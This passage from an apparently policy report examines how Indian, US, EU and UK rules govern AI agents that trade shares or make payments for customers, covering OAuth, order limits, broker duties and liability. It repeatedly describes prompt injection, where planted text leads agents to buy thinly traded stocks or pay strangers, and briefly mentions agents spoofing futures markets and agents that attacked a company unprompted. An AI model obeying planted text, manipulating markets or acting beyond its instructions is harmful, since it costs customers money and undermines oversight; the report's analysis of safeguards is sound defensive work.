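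Detailed grants also take more work to build than scopes. For each type, a broker has to write a consent screen, decide how to compare old and new grants, and program its trading server to check every field. Daily limits also require the running total and reservations. A separate account gives a customer much of the same protection with systems that brokers already have, which may be why Robinhood and Coinbase chose it.

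VRPs probably spread because a regulator required the work and the banks shared one set of fields. Brokers could agree on a similar set without being required to. The account, the share, the maximum per order, the maximum per day, the total and the end date would cover most of the unwanted orders in this section, and customers already understand all six.

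## India's rule that retail trading software must use OAuth

Since 1 April 2026, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) has required every broker that lets retail customers trade through software to use OAuth. Its rules also help the authorities trace automated orders and slow down software that sends too many. But they don't require a broker to limit which shares an agent may buy or how much it may spend, so a token as broad as CrossTrade's would comply.

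### What the circular requires

SEBI's *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), a circular dated 4 February 2025, covers "algos", meaning software that generates orders automatically. It doesn't mention AI agents. Most of the duties fall on brokers:

- A broker may not run an open API, an interface that any software can use. It must issue a separate key for each pairing of customer and software vendor.
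- The software must connect from a static IP address, a fixed internet address that the broker has approved in advance.
- OAuth must be the only form of authentication, and brokers must discontinue all others.
- Customers must log in with two factors, such as a password and a code from a phone.
- Every automated order must carry an identifier issued by the exchange.
- A vendor's algos need the exchange's permission. An algo that a customer wrote needs registration only if it sends orders faster than a set rate.

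A vendor acts as the broker's agent, so the broker must handle complaints about it. The exchanges test algos, watch their orders and can use a "kill switch" to halt all orders from a particular algo.

The circular treats OAuth as a way to log in. It expands the name as "Open Authentication", although OAuth is a standard for authorisation, which concerns what software may do once somebody has logged in. The circular doesn't mention scopes, so a broker could meet the OAuth requirement with a single permission covering every function of the account.

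API keys are also still used, but in a reduced role. At Zerodha, a large Indian broker, a request needs both the application's key and an access token from the customer's login, so a stolen key is useless by itself. Zerodha says the token is valid only for the trading day of that login.

### Ten orders a second, and where the software must run

The National Stock Exchange of India (NSE) and the brokers' industry body supplied the details. The threshold for registration is ten orders a second on each exchange, according to Finsec Law Advisors' *NSE Releases Implementation Standards for Retail Participation in Algorithmic Trading*. Brokers must monitor the order rate in real time and reject orders above the threshold unless they come from a registered algo. Customers can change their fixed IP address at most once a calendar week and can share it only with family. Brokers must end every API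 session daily.

Ready-made algos must run on the broker's own servers, and their orders must start there. NSE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* calls this central to the broker's control over risk and to keeping data confidential. "Tech-savvy" investors, who write their own algos, are exempt and run the software themselves from their own fixed IP address.

NSE counts every order that a customer sends through an API as an algo order, even if it comes from an agent that buys one share a month. Algos may not place market orders, which trade at whatever price is available. In commodities, they also may not place immediate-or-cancel orders, which lapse if they can't trade at once. The ban on market orders is useful for agents because each order has to state a price limit, although the agent still chooses the limit.

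Each order's tag includes a numeric code. Under NSE's *Corrigendum to “Safer participation of Retail investors in Algorithmic trading”* (2025), the code for an order sent through a customer's API connection starts with twelve 4s, and its thirteenth digit must be one that marks an algo order. If the customer types the order into a broker's website, the code starts with twelve 1s and the thirteenth digit must be a non-algo one. The exchange can therefore distinguish software orders from manual ones, but it can't tell from this tag whether the software is a language model or a simple script.

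Unregistered algos also share a generic identifier, according to Zerodha's *A comprehensive overview of NSE’s circular on the new retail algo trading* (2025). If one customer's agent went wrong, using the kill switch on that identifier would presumably halt other customers' software too, so the broker would do better to block only that customer's key.

### Postponements and the warning of November 2026

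The rules were due to take effect on 1 August 2025. In July SEBI moved the date to 1 October, after brokers and vendors asked for more time. On 30 September, SEBI (2025) postponed it again for brokers who weren't ready. They had to apply to register a product and at least one strategy by 31 October, complete registration by 30 November, and join a test session by 3 January 2026. Those who missed these deadlines could not take on new retail customers for API trading from 5 January. The full framework has applied to all brokers since 1 April 2026.

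The exemption for people who write their own software soon caused problems. Akila News, a Gujarati outlet, reported in November 2026 that NSE had told brokers and vendors on 20 November not to give fixed-address access to anyone outside the "tech-savvy" category, with immediate effect. Customers who use a vendor's ready-made algorithm must go through a provider on the exchange's approved list.

Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026) adds that each tech-savvy client must sign an undertaking. The client confirms that they qualify and gives up the right to use the exchange's grievance process for losses caused by the algorithm's logic. If an agent misreads "₹1,000" as "1,000 shares", the loss would probably fall into that category, so the client would have to seek compensation elsewhere.

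A broker that fails to get the undertaking may have to pay ₹5,000 per client, up to ₹100,000. The penalty reaches that maximum at 20 clients, so it is a weak deterrent for a broker with thousands. Akila News reports that the maximum applies to a first breach, so repeat offenders may pay more.

SEBI is preparing separate guidelines on AI. Its chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, said in October that they would include accountability standards, kill switches and human oversight, according to IANS's *SEBI plans graded broker compliance, AI sandbox and corporate bond market reforms* (2026). Business Today's *SEBI's AI rules* (2026) reported on 21 November that SEBI was still working on the guidelines and that it was unclear who would be responsible for an AI system's bad recommendation.

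### An AI agent hosted abroad

An Indian customer may want Claude or ChatGPT to place orders directly from its provider's cloud. The customer couldn't register the provider's IP address as their own, because the provider's computers serve many customers and only family members may share an address. Those computers may also connect from changing addresses. The circular doesn't require the address to be in India, so using a foreign provider isn't itself a problem.

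The customer can get round this by keeping the model away from the broker:

1. The customer writes a trading program, runs it on a rented server with a fixed address, and registers that address with the broker.
2. Each trading day the customer logs in with two factors, and the program receives a token for the day.
3. The program sends prices and the customer's instruction to the model abroad. The model replies with the order it wants to place.
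4. The program sends that order to the broker from the registered address.
5. The broker checks the address, key, token and order rate, applies its own risk controls, and passes the tagged order to the exchange.

This seems to satisfy every rule, provided the customer wrote the program. But the broker sees only the customer's server, so it can trace the order to the right person without learning that a model in another country chose it, or which model. Data on the customer's holdings may also go abroad in step 3, although confidentiality was one of NSE's reasons for keeping ready-made algos on brokers' servers.

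It is unclear who counts as having written the program. Flattrade's *Understanding NSE's Guidelines for Client-Generated Algos*, a broker's guide to the 2025 standards, counts software that a customer obtained from a third-party developer as client-generated. NSE's November warning reserves fixed addresses for investors who use programming knowledge to develop their own algos. A customer who can't program but has an AI model write the code falls between the two, as does one who downloads a finished agent and types in a strategy.

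The provider could instead become an approved vendor, but the conditions are poorly suited to a language model. SEBI requires extra steps for "black box" algos, whose logic the user can't see or reproduce, and a large language model almost certainly counts as one. The vendor must register as a research analyst, keep a detailed research report on each algo, and register the algo again whenever its logic changes. Replacing the model with a newer version would probably count as a change.

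The algo would also have to run on the broker's server, and a model provider is unlikely to hand over a commercial model for this. The vendor could put a small program on the broker's server and have it call the model elsewhere, but then the model making the decisions would be outside the broker's control, which defeats the purpose of the hosting rule. NSE's published answers don't cover this arrangement.

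### What Zerodha's Kite MCP allows

Zerodha launched an MCP server, Kite MCP, in May 2025. A customer adds it to Claude or another assistant and logs in on Zerodha's own page with a password and a one-time code. The assistant can then read holdings, positions, available funds and market prices. It doesn't need a static IP address for this, because the requirement applies to placing orders, not reading data, according to Zerodha's *What is a static IP and how to add one*.

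As of late November 2026, Zerodha said that order placement was unavailable "except for GTT orders", so the "Read-only access" promised on its product page isn't quite read-only. A GTT (good till triggered) order waits until the share reaches a chosen price and then goes to the market.

That exception covers this report's example of buying a small amount of a share when it falls 2%. If the share closed at ₹500, the agent could set a trigger at ₹490 to buy two shares and stop monitoring the price. It could also set a trigger for 400 shares, or for a thinly traded stock that planted text had recommended. Zerodha may check the size of such orders, but an agent that can create them doesn't have read-only access.

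The exception also differs from practice at Angel One, another broker, whose *Important Updates to SmartAPI in Compliance with SEBI Guidelines* lists creating, changing and cancelling GTT orders among the operations that need a fixed address. Kite MCP's setup steps don't include providing one. This may be because the assistant's requests pass through Zerodha's server, so the order comes from Zerodha's own address.

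Zerodha gave two reasons other than SEBI's rules for the missing order tools, though the rules are also a plausible explanation. Its *Introducing Kite MCP* said that customers couldn't place orders because the product was still in beta. *Kite MCP Server*, the software's documentation, says that the hosted version leaves out "potentially destructive trading operations for security". Customers who run the software with their own API keys can use its tools for placing, changing and cancelling orders, but since April 2026 they have also needed a fixed IP address.

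Zerodha's caution about the product therefore came before the rules, which now give the company another reason not to change the product. A reader commenting on Zerodha's 2025 overview asked whether an agent that places orders had to meet any requirements for an MCP server, but nobody answered there.

Leaving the tools out protects customers better than any of SEBI's login requirements, because planted text can't make an agent use a tool that the server doesn't have.

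### What the rules stop

For example, a customer with ₹200,000 in cash tells an agent to make one purchase of up to ₹1,000 of the ₹500 share when its price falls to ₹490. The agent runs on the customer's own server, with a registered address and today's token. The table omits the broker's own risk controls, which vary.

| Order | Result under the SEBI and NSE rules |
|---|---|
| Buy 2 shares with a limit of ₹490 | Allowed |
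| Buy 400 shares with a limit of ₹490, or ₹196,000 | Allowed |
| Buy ₹190,000 of a thinly traded stock, with a price limit | Allowed |
| Buy 2 shares every minute while the price is ₹490 | Allowed |
| Buy 2 shares with a market order | Refused because of the order type |
| Send 20 orders in one second | The broker rejects those above ten |
| Buy 2 shares from a thief's computer | Refused because of the address |

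The speed limit of ten orders a second is far too high to catch most mistakes by an agent. The agent that buys every minute stays far below it, yet spends the whole ₹200,000 in under three and a half hours. Zerodha's separate limit of 3,000 orders a day, which it raises for some customers, wouldn't stop that agent either. The speed limit makes more sense as protection for the exchange, since a program stuck in a fast loop could send thousands of orders before anyone noticed.

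The rules protect much better against theft. The 3Commas thieves used keys that had worked for months or years. In India a key also needs a token from that day's two-factor login, so an old database of keys would be nearly useless to a thief. The fixed address also protects against a thief who copies a live token, unless the thief can send orders through the customer's server or the vendor's system.

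Daily logout also limits how long an agent can trade without its customer, who has to log in again each trading day. An American customer might approve an agent once and forget about it. Daily logout is a form of least privilege, and the only one that the rules impose on the token itself, but it doesn't limit the size of the orders an agent places after login. Brokers must still apply their own risk controls, but like American controls on orders, these don't depend on what the customer told the agent.

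### Objections from retail traders

SEBI justifies the key and fixed address as ways to identify the vendor and investor behind each order. Many of the traders who commented on Zerodha's overview in 2025 accepted the aim but found the address hard to get. One said that the internet provider Airtel wanted the name of a registered business, and that another provider didn't serve his area. Renting a cloud server solves the problem, but another trader called that "overkill" for small hobbyists. The rule applies even to people who trade very little, such as one commenter who runs self-written algos from home and places around 12 orders a day.

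Others objected to disclosing their strategies. A customer whose software exceeds ten orders a second must register it, which one trader took to mean revealing a private strategy to the exchange. Zerodha replied that institutions already do this and that NSE must keep the information confidential. The requirement affects few people, since hardly any retail strategy needs that speed.

The complaint about IP addresses is stronger. The API key and two-factor login already identify the customer, so the address adds little to traceability when people trade for themselves. It is more useful against thieves and unapproved vendors who run many customers' accounts from one server. NSE's November warning suggests that some vendors had avoided the address requirement by having ordinary customers classified as tech-savvy.

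One commenter asked Zerodha whether retail traders could be exempt from the fixed-address requirement based on their capital, profits or number of orders. Limits built into the token would be a better basis for an exemption. If a broker issued a token that could spend at most ₹5,000 a day on a short list of heavily traded shares, a thief or a faulty agent could do little damage from any address, and SEBI could reasonably drop the fixed-address requirement for it. This would give customers a reason to ask for narrow permissions and brokers a reason to build them.

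## United States rules for brokers and customers who use agents

The United States has no equivalent of SEBI's circular. No federal rule requires retail brokers to use OAuth, end every session daily or register customers' trading software. Brokers have older duties that apply to every order they accept, whether a person or an agent produced it. These duties would stop some of an agent's worst mistakes, but a customer whose agent buys the wrong shares with the customer's own money gets little protection from them and will probably bear the loss.

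### The Market Access Rule

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in 2010. It applies to a broker that can send orders to a stock exchange or similar trading system, or that lets others send orders through its connection. The broker must have controls designed to reject an order before it reaches the market if:

- it would take the customer or the broker over a credit or capital limit that the broker set in advance
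- its price or size is outside the broker's limits, either alone or together with other orders over a short period
- it appears to duplicate another order
- the customer may not trade that security, or the order would break another rule that applies before entry

Faulty software at Knight Capital, a large trading firm, sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 and cost the firm more than $460 million. The SEC found that Knight's controls were inadequate and fined it $12 million in 2013, in the first case under the rule.

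The rule would help less in the earlier example, where a customer with $20,000 in cash wants to buy $100 of a stock priced at $49. If the agent tried to spend $25,000, the credit check would block the order, and the price check should block an offer of $490 a share. But an order for 100 shares at $49 costs $4,900, which the customer can afford. Orders of that size are also common among retail customers, so a broker that treated them as errors would refuse many good orders. A second $100 purchase an hour after the first probably wouldn't look like a duplicate either.

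The SEC designed the financial checks to limit the broker's exposure. A customer who pays in cash exposes the broker to almost no loss, however badly the agent spends the money. The rule mentions finer limits, such as a limit for each security, "where appropriate", but it doesn't require brokers to let customers choose them. A broker could still offer that choice with much the same technology, by checking each order against a customer's $100 limit as well as its own higher one.

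The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, though it may assign some of them to another broker. A limit in the agent's prompt therefore doesn't count towards compliance, and a limit in an outside gateway like PolicyLayer's counts only if the broker controls it.

The firm that applies the rule may not be the customer's own broker. Many US retail brokers send orders to wholesale trading firms, which fill some directly and send others to an exchange. For orders sent to an exchange, the wholesaler's "customer" in the credit check may be the retail broker, whose limit would be far too high to protect one person.

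The rule is also limited to securities. CrossTrade's customers trade futures, which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates. CFTC Rule 1.73 requires the firms that clear futures trades to set limits for each customer and screen automated orders against those limits. Ordinary cryptocurrency trades generally fall outside both rules.

### Supervision and record keeping

FINRA's Rule 3110 requires a broker to supervise its staff and business through a system reasonably designed to keep them within the law. *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, explains that FINRA told brokers in June 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. If a broker's employee gets a stock tip from ChatGPT and recommends the stock to a customer, the recommendation must still be in the customer's best interest, and Debevoise says that blaming the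 AI is no defence.

A customer's agent isn't on the broker's staff, so Rule 3110 doesn't clearly require the broker to review its decisions. The broker must still watch for manipulation, and seeing many accounts helps it do so. Debevoise suggests that firms using AI investigate if many clients suddenly start buying similar small-company shares. The same check could detect prompt injection. If a forum post tricked 500 customers' agents into buying one thinly traded stock, the broker would see all 500 orders, even though each might look harmless by itself.

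SEC Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 require brokers to record each order's terms, account and time, among other details, and to keep the record for at least three years. If a customer entered the order electronically, the broker must note that too. A record of the $4,900 purchase could meet these requirements without showing that an agent placed the order or that the customer had asked for $100.

Rule 17a-4 also requires brokers to keep powers of attorney and other evidence that a customer has given someone discretion over an account. It is unclear whether an OAuth grant to an agent counts as such evidence. If it does, the broker would have to keep a record of what the customer approved, which would help in a dispute. But if the grant had only a plain trade scope, the record would show only that the customer let the agent trade.

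### FINRA's guidance on agents

FINRA's 2026 oversight report, released on 9 December 2025, was its first to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA (2025) warns that agents may act beyond "the user's actual or intended scope and authority". The warning therefore covers both an agent that exceeds its permissions and one that stays within them but does something the user didn't want. FINRA also notes that a long chain of reasoning can be hard to audit and a general-purpose agent may not know enough about finance.

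In a report, FINRA suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access, where to involve a person, and how to track and restrict the agent's actions. For generative AI in general, it suggests keeping logs of prompts and outputs and recording which model version was in use. Its examples of good technology management include least privilege for "human and non-human accounts". FINRA states that the report creates no new requirements, so none of this is binding.

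This guidance is for firms that build or use agents themselves, as is Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a January 2026 post by FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer. He lists six types of agent that brokers had begun to explore, including "trade execution agents" that analyse markets, devise strategies and place trades.

FINRA published its 2027 report on 7 December 2026. Almazora reports that 25% of member firms have told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. The suggested safeguards for agents include:

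- narrow access to systems
- no reach into systems for trading, payments or changing accounts
- detailed logs of the agent's activity
- clear authority to shut the agent down

The second suggestion probably applies only to the agents that brokers use in their own work, such as one that summarises documents. FINRA's two earlier publications were about firms' own agents, and Almazora presents the new advice alongside the figures on firms' use of AI. However, one sentence Almazora quotes from the report describes risks of agents "regardless of their specific use case", which is broad enough to include customers' agents. If the suggestion did apply to customers, it would rule out trading agents altogether.

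Robinhood's in-app agents are the hardest to classify. The customer gives the instructions, but Robinhood hosts the agent and offers it specifically for trading. If FINRA's suggestion covers these agents, Robinhood is doing the opposite. FINRA could settle this by stating which agents the suggestion covers.

The other three suggestions would work well for customers' agents. A broker could limit the agent's access through scopes or a separate account, log every tool call and let the customer disconnect the agent. Shutdown authority should also include cancelling pending orders, because revoking a token doesn't cancel them.

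FINRA's *Know the Risks of Auto-Trading Services Offered by Unregistered Entities* warns investors to be careful about giving a trading service their brokerage username and password. OAuth removes the need to share them. FINRA also recommends using its BrokerCheck tool to check that a provider is registered. This is less useful for a customer who connects Claude or ChatGPT, because the companies that make general-purpose models mostly operate outside securities regulation.

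### The House letter of 23 June 2026

Members of the House Financial Services Committee wrote to SEC chairman Paul Atkins four weeks after Robinhood launched Agentic Trading. The copy of the letter from the Office of Rep. Bill Foster (2026) names seven Democrats, led by Foster and Brad Sherman. Some reports say eight because a press release from the next day, *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026), adds Brittany Pettersen.

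The members asked for written answers by 31 July to 13 questions, which in shortened form are:

1. How far has the SEC consulted brokers and AI companies about agentic trading?
2. Did it give any of them formal approval, an exemption or guidance before launch?
3. What safeguards does it require or recommend?
4. What duties and liability do AI developers have when their agents trade for retail investors?
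5. Has it required or recommended limits on funding, positions or order sizes, or approval procedures, transaction logs, dispute processes or restrictions on data access?
6. Does a customer's use of a third-party agent change, limit or remove any of the broker's duties?
7. When must an agent or its developer register as a broker, dealer, investment adviser or associated person?
8. Must agents, or the people who control them, act in the user's best interest, disclose conflicts and keep records?
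9. What analysis has the SEC done of whether generative models can comply with securities law?
10. Do any rules restrict how developers use or sell investors' data?
11. Has the SEC studied whether similar agents could trade as a herd and make markets more volatile?
12. Has it assessed the risk that agents act on hallucinations, old or manipulated information, prompt injection or social media rumours?
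13. Does it have enough legal power, or must Congress act?

The fifth question is the most practical, and the Market Access Rule already provides part of the answer. It requires size limits on orders but lets the broker choose them. Brokers have adopted some of the other safeguards themselves. A separate account limits funding, and Robinhood has an approval setting. But the question's examples don't include a cap on total purchases or the number of trades, so they wouldn't prevent losses from repeated buying and selling.

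### Whether a third-party agent changes a broker's duties

The sixth question matters most to customers because brokers describe outside agents as third-party tools. Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* reports that the members worry this description could let brokers avoid normal investor protections.

The Market Access Rule, the rules on records and the duty of best execution clearly still apply to an order, however the customer produced it. Best execution requires a broker to look for the most favourable terms reasonably available when it carries out the order. If the customer wanted two shares but the agent orders 100, the broker must try to get a good price for all 100.

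Under the SEC's Regulation Best Interest, a broker must act in the customer's best interest when it recommends a trade or strategy. If a customer connects Claude to Robinhood and Claude suggests a stock, Robinhood can plausibly argue that it made no recommendation. That argument is weaker for an in-app agent that Robinhood supplies. If a court or the SEC treated that agent's choices as Robinhood's recommendations, Robinhood would have to consider whether each one suited the customer.

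A disclaimer can't remove a duty that applies, because Section 29(a) of the Securities Exchange Act voids any contract term that waives compliance with the Act or the rules under it. But a broker can argue that the duty never arose, as Robinhood could about the recommendation from Claude.

### The SEC's response

The SEC doesn't seem to have answered the letter publicly. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) reports no public reply by 13 August, two weeks after the deadline, and there is no sign of one since. The SEC may have replied privately. The post also points out that the letter is a request, not a subpoena, and that agencies often answer members of the minority party late or never.

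Atkins had partly answered this before the letter in a speech, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*. He said that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy" and must tell investors how they use them. He also said the SEC would not dictate which models firms use. These were his own views, not formal SEC policy, but they suggest that detailed rules for agents are unlikely under his leadership.

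For outside agents, elmerdata.ai objects that it is unclear who "deployed" the tool when the broker provides the account, a developer provides the model and the customer connects them. This is a good objection, but the principle still has some use here because the broker did deploy the MCP server and its order tool. Suppose the tool has an "amount" field and the broker doesn't specify whether it means dollars or shares. If the model enters 100 and buys 100 shares, Atkins's principle would make the broker at least partly responsible.

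The members also urged the SEC to revisit its 2023 proposal, withdrawn in June 2025, on conflicts of interest in software that predicts or influences investors' behaviour. The proposal would have applied to brokers and advisers, so reviving it unchanged would not directly regulate the developer of a model that a customer connects.

### Payments under Regulation E

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, protects consumers against unauthorised electronic payments from their accounts. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. A consumer who loses a card or other "access device" is liable for at most $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of learning of the loss, and at most $500 if they tell it later. A consumer who fails to report an unauthorised transfer within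 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it may also have to bear later losses that prompt notice would have prevented.

An exception applies when a consumer gives someone an access device. That person's transfers count as authorised until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. Under the official commentary, the consumer is fully liable even if the person exceeds the authority given. For example, if you give a friend your card and PIN to withdraw $100 and the friend takes $500, you are liable for the full $500.

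An AI agent with permission to make bank payments may fall under the same exception, although the exception was written with family members and co-workers in mind. The table shows the likely results if the exception applies.

| What happens | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| The agent pays a shop $4,900 when the customer asked for $100 | Authorised, so the customer bears the loss |
| Planted text tricks the agent into paying a stranger | Uncertain, but the bank has a strong argument that it was authorised |
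| A thief copies the agent's token and pays himself | Unauthorised, so the bank bears most of a loss that the customer reports promptly |
| The agent makes a payment after the customer told the bank to end its access | Unauthorised |
| The agent makes a payment after the customer only deleted its app | Probably authorised, because the bank had no notice |

Prompt injection is the hardest case. The commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if a criminal obtained the access device through fraud or robbery. A customer could argue that the attacker committed fraud and in effect started the payment. The bank would reply that the attacker never obtained the token and that the customer's own agent made the payment. The Grok theft raises the same difficulty, since the thief influenced the agent without taking its credentials.

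It is also unclear whether an OAuth token is an access device. The regulation defines one as a card, code or other means of access that the consumer may use to start a transfer, but normally only the agent's software uses the token. If the token isn't an access device, the exception wouldn't apply, and the outcome would depend on whether the agent had actual authority to pay $4,900. The customer could argue that the agent had authority to pay only $100. The bank might reply that the agent was just the customer's software, so the customer made the payment. The law puts the burden of proof on the bank, which would help a customer who had kept a record of the instruction.

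### The exclusion for securities

Regulation E gives customers much less protection for trades. It excludes transfers whose main purpose is to buy or sell a security or commodity that the SEC or CFTC regulates, or that the customer trades through a broker that either agency regulates. A customer therefore can't use Regulation E to recover $20,000 spent on a worthless stock, whether the agent bought it or a thief did using the agent's token.

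A customer may have better protection against a small theft of cash than against a large theft through trades. Suppose a thief sends himself $500 from a brokerage account. If Regulation E covers the account, as it may when the customer also uses it for everyday payments, the customer could recover most or all of the money. The regulation doesn't apply if the thief instead makes the account buy $20,000 of overpriced shares from him.

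The law is less settled for cryptocurrency. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in January 2025 to apply Regulation E to some crypto accounts, but withdrew the proposal that May. The withdrawal left customers of exchanges such as Coinbase to argue in court that Regulation E covers their accounts.

Customers with unwanted securities trades mostly have to rely on state law. Under Article 8 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the states have adopted, a broker that transfers a customer's securities on an ineffective order must generally restore them. An order is effective if it came from the customer or from someone with power to act for the customer. The duty to restore securities could help a customer whose shares were sold by a thief. For an unwanted purchase, the customer would probably have to rely on the account contract and the general law of agency.

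Under the doctrine of apparent authority in agency law, a customer who leads a broker to reasonably believe that someone may act for them can be bound by that person's actions, even if those actions go against private instructions. A court might not treat software as a legal agent, but the same reasoning could apply to its orders. By approving a trade scope, the customer has told the broker that orders from this application are acceptable. The broker never saw the instruction to spend only $100, so it could reasonably accept the $4,900 order.

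A narrower grant would improve the customer's position. If the customer had approved a limit of $100 per order, the broker would know that a $4,900 order exceeded it and could hardly claim that it believed the order was authorised. Detailed permissions would both block bad orders and give the customer evidence in a dispute.

Courts may take a long time to settle these points because brokerage contracts usually require arbitration, and arbitrators often give no detailed reasons for their awards.

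### Trades that break the law without a guilty mind

Robinhood's terms make the customer assume all risk for an agent's trades. *Agents at the Gate* (LexBlog, 2026), by lawyers at Husch Blackwell, suggests that this risk could include civil, regulatory and criminal violations by the agent. A private contract can allocate costs between Robinhood and its customer, but it can't make the customer guilty of a crime. Many market offences require intent, which is hard to prove when a model devised the trade.

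The Commodity Exchange Act defines spoofing as placing a bid or offer with the intent to cancel it before it trades. Suppose a customer tells an agent to sell one futures contract for the best price. The agent places orders to buy 30 contracts, which makes demand look stronger and pushes the price up. It then sells the one contract and cancels the 30 orders. A trader who planned this would be spoofing, but the customer only asked for a good price, and the developer may never have considered futures.

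The CFTC has held firms responsible for trading by their algorithms, but according to LexBlog, it is unclear how those cases apply to an agent that generates and withdraws orders by its own logic. In December 2024, CFTC staff reminded firms that existing law covers their use of AI, but didn't explain how to establish intent. After OpenAI's agents attacked another company without human instruction, Hall asked in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* whether anything can replace proof of intent when no person is behind a financial crime.

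Recklessness is enough for some fraud and manipulation charges, which narrows the gap. A customer who notices the agent placing and cancelling 30 orders every day, and lets it continue because it makes money, would be at much greater risk of such a charge than one who sees it happen once and disconnects the agent.

### Whether the customer should pay

The main argument for holding customers liable is that they chose the agent, gave it instructions and keep any profit. Suppose the agent misreads an order and buys 100 shares at $49 instead of about two. If the price rises to $53, the customer gains $400 and is unlikely to complain. If it falls to $45, the customer loses $400 instead of about $8. A rule that refunded every misread order would let customers keep the accidental gains and hand back the losses. Some would also claim that losing trades they had asked for were mistakes.

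Customers can't inspect a model and have little power to negotiate. A customer who wants the agent to spend at most $100 a day can't enforce that limit if neither the broker nor the application offers it. It seems unfair to blame someone for giving an agent too much power when the consent screen offered only "trade" and "don't trade".

### Whether the broker should pay

The broker earns money from the trading and is the only party that sees every order and can refuse it. It can also add a spending limit for all customers at once, and making it liable would give it a good reason to do so. Banks have a similar incentive under Regulation E, since they usually have to refund customers for thefts that their security fails to stop.

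A broker that never received a customer's instruction can't detect that an outside agent misread it. If brokers had to pay for every mistake these agents made, they might ban them or demand to see customers' conversations with them, and the customers who use these agents would dislike either.

These objections don't apply to an order that breaks a limit the customer has set with the broker. They are also unconvincing for in-app agents, because Robinhood can compare a customer's prompt with the trade. It could therefore refund customers when the agent clearly misread the prompt, without paying for trades that simply turned out badly.

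### Whether the developer should pay

Developers are best placed to fix a model that misreads instructions or follows planted text. One defect can affect thousands of customers who each lose too little to justify a lawsuit. If developers paid nothing for such losses, they would have less reason to prevent them.

Liability is harder to assign when several companies supply parts of the agent. One might train the model, another write the program that runs it, and a third provide the news feed that contains the planted text. LexBlog compares this with the dispute over whether developers of crypto protocols are liable for what people do with them, which years of litigation did not definitively settle. Many developers of general-purpose models never intended them for trading, although that excuse is weaker for a company that advertises a connection to a broker.

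Securities law could apply to some developers. According to Debevoise, a company may count as a broker if its tool effects trades for others, and as an investment adviser if it is in the business of giving advice on securities for pay. LexBlog says it is unsettled how the definition of a broker applies to firms that license or integrate trading agents. This matters for companies like PolicyLayer, which pass an agent's orders to a registered broker.

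Registration would bring supervision and duties owed to customers, but customers might still not recover their losses. In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the Advisers Act lets clients cancel an unlawful advisory contract and recover what they paid under it, but not their investment losses. A customer who paid $20 a month for an agent that lost $4,900 might therefore recover only the subscription fees under that Act. Many states also restrict claims for negligence or defective products when the only harm is financial.

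The fairest way to divide losses would probably depend on who could have prevented them. Brokers should have to let customers set limits on order size and total purchases, and should cover the loss if they accept an order above those limits. Customers should bear the losses from ordinary bad trades within the limits. If an agent clearly misreads an instruction, the company that supplied the agent should pay. For an in-app agent, that would be the broker. The company could then seek a contribution from the model's developer, with far more bargaining power than a customer who had lost $400.

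## European and British rules on consent and automated orders

When a customer in the European Union or Britain approves an online payment, the approval generally covers one amount and one payee. If the customer approves €50 for a plumber, an agent can't use that approval to send the plumber €500 or to pay somebody else. Banks have had to limit approvals in this way since 2019, and the result is close to task-scoped authorisation. No such rule covers orders for shares, so customers have much less protection if an agent makes a mistaken trade than if it makes a mistaken payment.

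### Approval tied to amount and payee

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) requires "strong customer authentication" when a customer starts an electronic payment. The customer must use at least two of three kinds of proof: something they know, such as a password, something they have, such as a phone, and something they are, such as a fingerprint. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out the details. If an agent prepares the plumber's payment, the process goes like this:

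1. The agent's software asks the bank to pay €50 to the plumber.
2. The bank shows the customer the amount and the payee.
3. The customer approves, perhaps with a fingerprint on a registered phone. This generates an authentication code that is specific to €50 and to the plumber.
4. The bank checks that the code matches the payment, then sends the money. It may accept each code only once.

Under Article 5, any change to the amount or the payee makes the code invalid, so the agent has to go back to the customer. It doesn't matter whether the agent misread the instruction or followed planted text. The single use also prevents repeated payments, which PAuth and the first version of AP2 did not clearly rule out. Britain kept the rule after leaving the EU, and the FCA's *Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication* has nearly identical wording. (The FCA is the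 Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's main financial regulator.)

The code protects the payment the customer approved, which may not be the one they intended. If planted text changes the payee before step 1, the bank will show the thief's name, and the customer has to notice it. An agent that can read the customer's text messages might enter a one-time password itself, without any person having checked the amount.

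The rule lets a customer approve a maximum when the final amount is unknown, as with a hotel bill. A customer can also approve a batch of payments at once, in which case the code covers the total and the list of payees. The EBA, the EU's banking regulator, confirmed this when asked about batches with thousands of account numbers. One small gap is that an agent could swap the amounts approved for two suppliers, say €300 and €200, without changing the total or the payees. The bank would need its other safeguards against tampering to catch the swap.

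The rule is hard to apply when the payee is unknown. AP2's sample instruction, to buy shoes from a permitted shop once they cost under $100, doesn't name one shop in advance. The law firm Pinsent Masons argues that these requirements suit payments started by people and fit badly with agents that make many payments. This criticism is fair for open-ended shopping, but batch approval could work well for an agent that pays the same six suppliers every month.

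### Payments that need no fresh approval

Banks may skip strong authentication in certain cases, though they don't have to. These exemptions from the European Commission's regulation matter most for agents:

| Exemption | Main conditions | Mistake it could let through |
|---|---|---|
| Small payments | At most €30 each, with a limit on the running total or number | Several unwanted small purchases |
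| Trusted payees | The customer has put the payee on a list at the bank | €500 to the plumber instead of €50 |
| Recurring payments | Same amount and payee each time, with the first one approved | Paying for a subscription the customer no longer wants |
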